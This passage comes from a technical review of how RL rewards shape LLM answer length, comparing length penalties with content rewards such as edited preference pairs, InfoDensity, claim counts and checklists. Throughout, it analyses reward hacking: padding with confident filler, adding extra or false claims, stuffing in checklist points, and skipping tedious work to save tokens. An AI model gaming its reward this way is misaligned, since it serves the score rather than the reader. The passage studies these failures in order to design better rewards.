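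Spreading information over more words doesn't necessarily save reading time. Clark and colleagues cite Smith and Levy (2013), who found that reading time rises with the logarithm of a word's improbability. If that relation held exactly, 5 bits would take about as long to read on one word as on two. An even spread helps if effort rises faster than the amount of information in a word, for instance because readers misunderstand a dense word and have to go back. If effort grew with the square of the information in each word, 5 bits would take 25 units of effort on one word, but 13 if split into 2 bits and 3 bits across two words.

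Speakers are more likely to include an optional "that" when what follows is hard to predict, according to research that Clark's group cites. They may add the word to help the listener, to give themselves time to find the next word, or both. Either way, people adjust their use of "that" to the sentence, whereas the penalised model left it out almost everywhere.

Redundancy also lets readers recover from mistakes. Answer D, the abbreviated reply about limescale, ends with "empty; reboil w/ fresh H2O; bin". A reader who doesn't recognise "std 1 hr" as an instruction to leave the kettle standing has no other clue to its meaning, and "bin" could refer to the water or the kettle. Answer B uses twice as many words for the same facts, but words such as "it" and "then" show what each instruction refers to and the order of the steps. Answer A also has redundancy, but most of it, such as "I hope this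 helps!", doesn't help readers follow the instructions.

A redundant word isn't padding if removing it makes readers take longer, misunderstand more often or have to reread. The effect also depends on the reader. An engineer may understand a chain of technical nouns at once, while a newcomer needs the prepositions that show how the nouns relate.

### What this does to the symptom argument

The best defence of length penalties, that a quality score protects useful content, held in Clark's experiment. But the score didn't depend on the choice of grammar, so only the length penalty affected that choice.

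Human raters can notice an awkward sentence, so a reward model trained on their choices may preserve readability better than a program that checks only the final answer. Clark and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards causes more compression than training on human feedback, which has tended to reward longer answers. The risk of hard-to-read text is probably greatest when a model learns to write briefly on mathematics and code and then uses the same style to explain its work to people.

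A better goal than density is for readers to get what they need with little effort and few mistakes, and the best density for that is usually below the maximum. The symptom argument also needs correcting, because it makes density look like the real goal and length a poor substitute for it. D contains twice as many needed facts per word as B but serves most readers worse. Replacing a length penalty with a reward for facts per word would worsen this problem, because it would favour every abbreviation that a fact-checker could still decode.

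### Checking a shortened model

The baseline run without a length penalty can also help show whether a shortcut or a change in grammar comes from the penalty or from reinforcement learning in general. The tests should include tedious tasks in which every item matters, such as counting errors in a document or returning a complete file after a small edit, because these give a penalised model many chances to save tokens by skipping work.

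The features in Clark's study are easy to count, but they can only show which passages may be hard to read. Some are normal in technical writing, and penalizing them could produce new kinds of awkward prose. A direct test of readability is to take sentences that the shortened model wrote, restore the optional words, and show each version to a separate group of readers who haven't seen either. If readers answer questions about the restored version faster or more accurately, the extra tokens were useful. If the results are the same, the developer can keep the short version.

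## Rewarding content rather than brevity

A length penalty depends on a separate quality score to protect useful content, and many quality scores do this poorly. Several newer methods are meant to reward the content itself. They define content in very different ways, and most still need some control on length, because an answer can contain everything the reader needs along with a lot of padding.

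### Pairs that separate content from length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates content from length in preference data by editing the answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote variants of each answer. Some keep the meaning and change the length, for instance by adding filler or deleting repetition. Others keep the length and make the content worse, for instance by removing a detail or changing a fact. Two answers count as equally long if they fall into the same one of five length ranges.

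In the invented answers about limescale, A (padded) and B (short and complete) contain the same three facts at different lengths, while B and C (two facts missing) are the same length but differ in content. ODIN, which splits the reward model's score into a quality part and a length part, has to learn from whatever pairs the data happens to contain.

The edited answers also make it possible to test whether length decided a preference. Suppose a reward model prefers a 90-word version of C, with extra chat about tea, to B. Cutting the chat turns that version back into C without changing its useful content. If the reward model now prefers B, its preference has flipped, and length probably caused the original choice. Kim and colleagues repeat this with several variants of each pair and calculate

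F = flipped preferences / all comparisons

A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flip (F > 0.5). By this test, length decided 47% of 49,861 preferences. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because the sample included only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. A reference reward model's choices also replaced the original labels, so the test measures that model's bias.

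For each biased pair, they add the length-matched comparison with the flipped label, such as B over C. They also add pairs in which an answer is preferred to a degraded version of about the same length. This produced about 412,000 training pairs. The labels on the degraded pairs are fairly reliable because the editing was meant to make the content worse. The flipped labels are less reliable because they are correct only if the reference reward model scores answers accurately once the lengths match.

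All these pairs compare answers of similar length, so training on them doesn't teach the reward model to prefer B to A. At best, it learns to score A and B equally. A policy would then gain nothing by adding padding or removing what it already had, so a small length penalty would still be useful.

### What the retrained reward model learned

Kim and colleagues tested their reward models directly and used them to train policies with PPO. In the table, "short preferred" is accuracy on pairs where people chose the clearly shorter answer. RewardBench is a collection of answers with known preferences. Length is the change in answer length from the model before PPO, and the win rates are against Llama 2 7B.

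| Reward model | Short preferred | RewardBench | Policy length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 48.6% | −1% | 19.0% | 28.5% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | −50% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Retrained on edited pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | −46% | 37.2% | 32.6% |

The direct tests are weak evidence. A reward model that chose at random would get about 50% in both columns, so retraining may have removed the preference for long answers without adding much of a preference for anything else. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

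The results for the policies look better. The policy trained on the edited pairs wrote about half as much as before and won more comparisons, even without a correction for length. Brevity alone can't explain this, because ODIN's policy was equally brief and won far fewer. The retrained reward model must therefore have given the policy a useful signal that RewardBench did not detect. But the policy's sharp drop in length suggests that the reward model had begun to score short answers higher, since equal scores for A and B would leave length roughly unchanged.

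All these models had 3 billion parameters and started from a reward model whose accuracy was close to chance. A developer with a more accurate reward model should check that retraining doesn't make it less accurate. Updating only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, left accuracy on the "short preferred" pairs at 24.8%, so the method seems to need full retraining.

### Entropy as a sign of progress

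Wei and colleagues argue that models write overly long reasoning traces because they reason poorly, taking wrong or redundant steps, and that rewarding better steps would shorten the traces. Their reward, InfoDensity, uses the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. They expect a good trace to reduce this uncertainty quickly and keep it low.

They tested the idea that a fall in entropy signals progress on mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. They measured entropy with five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. If the idea were right, entropy would fall more at correct steps than at wrong ones, but a randomly chosen correct step showed a larger fall than a randomly chosen wrong one between 49% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

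Whole solutions gave a clearer pattern. On average, entropy fell further and ended lower in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, although the fall was weaker for two Qwen3 models on two of the four problem sets. This justifies scoring the whole trace, but comparing correct and incorrect solutions doesn't show that entropy can identify a correct step that the model could have left out. That gap is serious because InfoDensity rewards only traces with correct final answers, where redundancy is a large part of what remains to fix.

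The quality score is

quality = 1 − (average of the envelope) / log 20

The envelope at each step is the highest entropy from that step to the end of the trace. If the model becomes uncertain again near the end, the envelope rises at earlier steps too. Wei and colleagues calculate entropy from the model's 20 most likely next tokens, so it can't exceed log 20 (about 3.0). In training, a "step" is a block of 50 tokens.

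They multiply quality by a length factor:

reward = quality × exp(−λ × z)

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the trace is than its group's average, and λ sets the strength of the length term. A trace with a wrong answer gets zero.

### How padding can raise the quality score

The following example is calculated from the published formula and is not a result that Wei and colleagues report. A trace has four steps with entropies of 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A padded version reaches the same correct answer, then adds four more steps, each with an entropy of 0.2, in which the model confidently repeats itself. The two traces form a group, and λ is 0.05, the value used in the main experiments.

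| | Average of the envelope | Quality | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 0.575 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Eight steps | 0.388 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The padding raises the quality score because the model is confident while writing it, which lowers the average uncertainty. Predictable filler can raise SimPO's average log-probability in the same way. The shorter trace scores higher overall only because of the length factor, and the padded trace would score higher if λ were below about 0.037.

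The result is also close enough to depend on which standard deviation the code uses. The calculation uses the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, which is larger in a group this small, the padded trace has the higher value, 0.840 to 0.837.

### What InfoDensity achieved

Wei and colleagues trained three models and averaged the results over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The table compares InfoDensity with O1-Pruner, which rewards traces for being shorter than reference traces, and ETR, which rewards a downward trend in entropy.

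| Method | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek 7B, accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.5% | 11,100 | 58.1% | 8,500 | 74.0% | 8,900 |
| O1-Pruner | 38.2% | 10,700 | 66.9% | 4,800 | 76.3% | 4,000 |
| ETR | 47.5% | 8,300 | 68.0% | 2,800 | 79.1% | 5,100 |
| InfoDensity | 50.8% | 7,500 | 72.2% | 4,500 | 78.1% | 4,200 |

InfoDensity made every model's outputs shorter and more accurate. Its lead over the other methods is less certain, because ETR used far fewer tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model and was slightly more accurate on Qwen3-8B. Two of the benchmarks also have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer can raise the score on either by about 3 points.

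Much of the gain in accuracy came from the model finishing its answers within the token limit. After InfoDensity training, the smallest model solved about 105 problems that it had previously failed, and failed about 30 that it had previously solved. On nearly all the newly solved problems, the original model had hit its 16,384-token limit, while the trained model needed 2,700 tokens on average. These cases fit the claim that long traces can be a sign of failing reasoning, but any training that stops a model from repeating itself might have led it to solve the same problems.

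None of the six baselines combined a check on the final answer with InfoDensity's length factor alone, so the results can't show how much the entropy score contributed. In the example above, the entropy score worked against the shorter trace, and with λ at 0.01 the padded trace would have earned the higher reward. In actual training, however, responses became short even at that setting.

A strong length factor overwhelmed the quality score. With λ between 0.01 and 0.1, the smallest model's validation accuracy ended between 57% and 60%. With λ at 0.5, it fell to about 37% and responses became drastically shorter. At 0.5, a trace one standard deviation longer than average needs 2.7 times the quality score of a trace one standard deviation shorter than average to get the same reward. At 0.05, it needs only 1.1 times the score. Quality scores for correct traces probably don't differ by a factor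 of 2.7, so the strong setting is close to simply rewarding short correct answers.

### Length terms in other reasoning rewards

Other methods that aim at redundancy have also kept a length term.

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) first uses DPO to favour correct traces with less redundancy, ranking redundancy partly by a trace's length relative to the average. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a lower reward for correct traces that are longer than the shortest correct one.

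*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a 31-billion-parameter judge model to score whether a response has valid steps, checks its answer, is clear and avoids dead ends, but its reward for conciseness is a separate score based on length. When a model is trained specifically for conciseness, only correct answers receive this reward, so a short wrong answer can't earn a high score.

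*APR* (2026) penalises particular redundant segments, on the grounds that a penalty on the whole trace may remove necessary steps. This targets redundancy more precisely, provided the method finds the right segments. If it labels a useful check as repetition, the model learns to skip the check, as it might under an ordinary length penalty.

### Rewards for the number of claims

A reward for accuracy can make a model say too little in its written answers, because an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain a false one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an answer only if a judge model found support for every claim in it. On questions about a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers in which every claim was supported rose from 47% to 79%, but the average number of claims fell from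 8.5 to 4.2.

The reward already included a small "information density penalty" to prevent this. The name is misleading for anyone who wants less padding, because the judge gives the full penalty to an answer that is sufficient but has no extra details, and no penalty to a rich and comprehensive one. Answer B would receive the full penalty even though it does exactly what the user asked.

Wang and colleagues then tried a reward equal to the number of claims in an answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became more detailed late in training, but they were less accurate than those from any other method compared, on all three benchmarks. They also tried rewarding an answer when a judge found it more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the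 judge preferred the shorter ones.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counts only supported claims and combines the count with accuracy and relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. "Win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before.

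Under this formula, a model can still increase its reward by adding false claims along with true ones. With λ at 0.1, and leaving out the last term, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 1.15, while an answer with 22 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 1.17. The ten extra true claims and two false ones raise the score whether or not the user needed any of them.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward of this kind with a smaller training budget. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a second set of questions, about a tenth of the published gains, and the level of detail fell. A longer run might have done better, but a claim count may not be enough to keep answers detailed.

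Rewarding a model for each claim it makes suits reference articles and research summaries, where readers want many facts. It's a poor way to reduce wordiness, because each additional fact adds to the reward.

### Checklists for each question

A checklist, or rubric, lists the facts an answer to a particular question should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used two language models to write checklists for 4,000 training questions and a third to merge them. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points. It can earn the remaining 0.2 for optional points, but only if it covers every required point.

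If the three facts about limescale are the required points and there are no optional ones, A, B and D each score 0.8, and C scores 0.27. The checklist penalizes C for its missing facts, which a word count doesn't measure, but it doesn't penalize the padding in A or the abbreviations in D.

The table shows the training results. "Supported" is the share of answers without an unsupported claim, "coverage" is the average checklist score, and "preference" is a judge's choice between the new answer and the original model's.

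| Reward | Qwen3-4B, supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B, supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, claim count, preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

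With the checklist alone, Qwen3-4B more than doubled its number of claims, while coverage rose by only about a fifth. A model can cover points on a checklist by making many claims without selecting the ones that matter, and here this also produced more errors.

The combined reward gave the best balance, but its effect on density depended on the model. Qwen3-4B made 56% more claims, and its coverage of the required content rose by 9%. DeepSeek's model made 8% fewer claims, and its coverage rose by 27%. A developer therefore has to measure length after this kind of training, even though the reward contains no length term.

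### Why checklists encourage long answers

Most checklists give much more weight to what an answer should include than to what it should leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 items from checklists for 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

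If training has made a model's answers worse, shortening them may not fix the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical checklists made answers less appropriate to the request, even though they satisfied more checklist items. A variant's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate. The paper concludes that length is "the vehicle" for the problem rather than its cause.

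This experiment is some of the best evidence that length remedies treat a symptom, because it changed the length of answers and the underlying fault remained. The paper attributes the fault to adding up points for separate items. Its method groups related items and has the judge assess each group as a whole. With the same limit of 2,048 tokens, answers from this method won 83% of decided blind comparisons in medicine and 79% in science against answers from ordinary checklist training.

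Checklist training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with detailed instructions and an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria. Average response length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. One possible reason is that extra text is more likely to break an instruction when the prompt contains many. A check with a second judge model was inconclusive, so part of the gain may reflect the preferences of the judge used in training.

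A developer can use the checklist to penalize padding. For the question about limescale, a hypothetical scoring rule might give one point for each needed fact, subtract a point if the answer has sentences the reader could skip, and subtract another if the reader has to work out what the answer means.

| | Needed facts | Skippable sentences | Hard to decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
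| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

This ranks B first without counting words. It works only if the judge model detects padding, and a judge with a length bias may not. Before training, the developer should test the judge on pairs like A and B, and on answers where a sentence looks skippable but contains a necessary warning.

### Preference training for evenly spread information

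Uniform information density, the idea that speakers avoid overloading any one word, can also serve as a training signal. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, keep SimPO's loss but replace its average log-probability with

reward = β × [ α × overall variation − (1 − α) × local unevenness ]

Overall variation is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities. Local unevenness measures how sharply information jumps from token to token. If three tokens in a row carry 1, 3 and 1 bits, the unevenness is |1 + 1 − 2 × 3| = 4. If they carry 1, 2 and 3 bits, it is |1 + 3 − 2 × 2| = 0. The reward therefore allows a text to move between easy and dense passages if the changes are gradual.

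In tests on Llama 3 8B, the method did about as well as SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 49.0%, compared with SimPO's 51.9%, when GPT-4 was the judge, and 63.2%, compared with SimPO's 60.8%, when a Llama model was the judge. Training shortened the answers by about 8%.

Answer length became a problem again when Li and Xu based the reward on overall variation alone. Rewarding high variation cut a Mistral model's answers to about half their original length, and rewarding low variation made them nearly five times as long. Both versions had lower win rates than the original model. Li and Xu suspect that training raised the reward by changing length, since a lot of nonsense text can even out the variation. The full method also made Mistral's answers almost three times their original length at one setting of the target margin, although neighbouring settings caused no such problem.

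Li and Xu also tested whether the trained model would use the optional word "that" where it makes the flow of information smoother. The trained model favoured "that" in 676 of these sentences, compared with 617 for SimPO and 495 for the original model. Each model's own probabilities determine which sentences count as needing the word, so the totals differ between models. As shares of those totals, the results are 78%, 77% and 73%, so the trained model has almost no advantage over SimPO.

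This reward measures how smoothly predictable a text is for the model. It doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or answers the question, so the preference labels have to supply that information. The reward may help counter the hard-to-read grammar that length pressure can produce, but reading tests with people would have to confirm this. It doesn't remedy padding, because padding can also be smoothly predictable.

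### Concise training data

Developers can also teach brevity through examples, before using any reward. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* trained its concise models on a public dataset that DatologyAI had curated to be concise and correct. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.1% accuracy when trained on the curated data, compared with 54.9% when trained on the original.

Short answers can be easier to mark as correct, so the DatologyAI team used a regression to compare the models at equal length. The curated models were still about 18 percentage points more accurate, averaged over three model sizes. The team also checked whether the models were brief because they refused to answer, and found that refusals explained at most 1.8% of the difference in length between the curated models and those of other developers.

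The size of the gain at equal length shows that curation did more than shorten the answers. The data may also have been more accurate or better suited to the tests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of concise examples. The 4-billion-parameter model's median answer was also only three tokens long. Teaching a model to answer "seven" instead of writing a sentence is much easier than teaching it which paragraphs of an explanation to leave out.

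Curation takes a lot of work at the start, but it needs no judge or length term during later training. How the curators choose or rewrite the examples determines what counts as content. If they keep only the shortest ones, they build a length penalty into the data, with the same risk of losing useful explanation.

### Costs, risks and uses

| Method | What it counts as content | Main cost | Likely way to exploit it | Best suited to |
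|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | Meaning that stays the same when length changes | About 19 variants per original pair, then retraining the reward model | Other features of style, such as lists | Chat and short explanations |
| InfoDensity | Low uncertainty across the trace | Recording token probabilities | Confident repetition | Reasoning with checkable answers |
| Claim count | Number of supported statements | Checking every claim in every training answer | True but irrelevant facts | Reference articles |
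| Checklist | Points a question calls for | Writing the checklists and judging every answer | Mentioning everything that might be on the list | Long answers with known requirements |
| Even information | Smooth changes in predictability | About the same as SimPO | Long, predictable text | Improving style alongside other rewards |
| Concise data | Whatever the curators keep | Rebuilding the training set | None during training, but the model copies any gaps in the examples | Short factual answers |

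Judging can be inexpensive. *Autorubric* reports a cost of about $12 for 50 training steps with a small Gemini model. Larger training runs with longer answers would cost much more, especially if the judge has to look up evidence for each claim.

For long answers, a checklist with items on padding and readability is the most promising option, because it can detect both missing and unnecessary content. For reasoning traces, a developer should start with a correctness reward and a mild length penalty, then add InfoDensity's quality score only if it improves accuracy at the same length. Edited pairs suit a developer who already plans to retrain a reward model.

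Any of these rewards needs a comparison that separates its effect from that of length. The developer can train one model with the content reward alone, one with the length term alone and one with both, and compare their quality at similar lengths. If the length term alone does as well as the combination, the content reward isn't worth adding.
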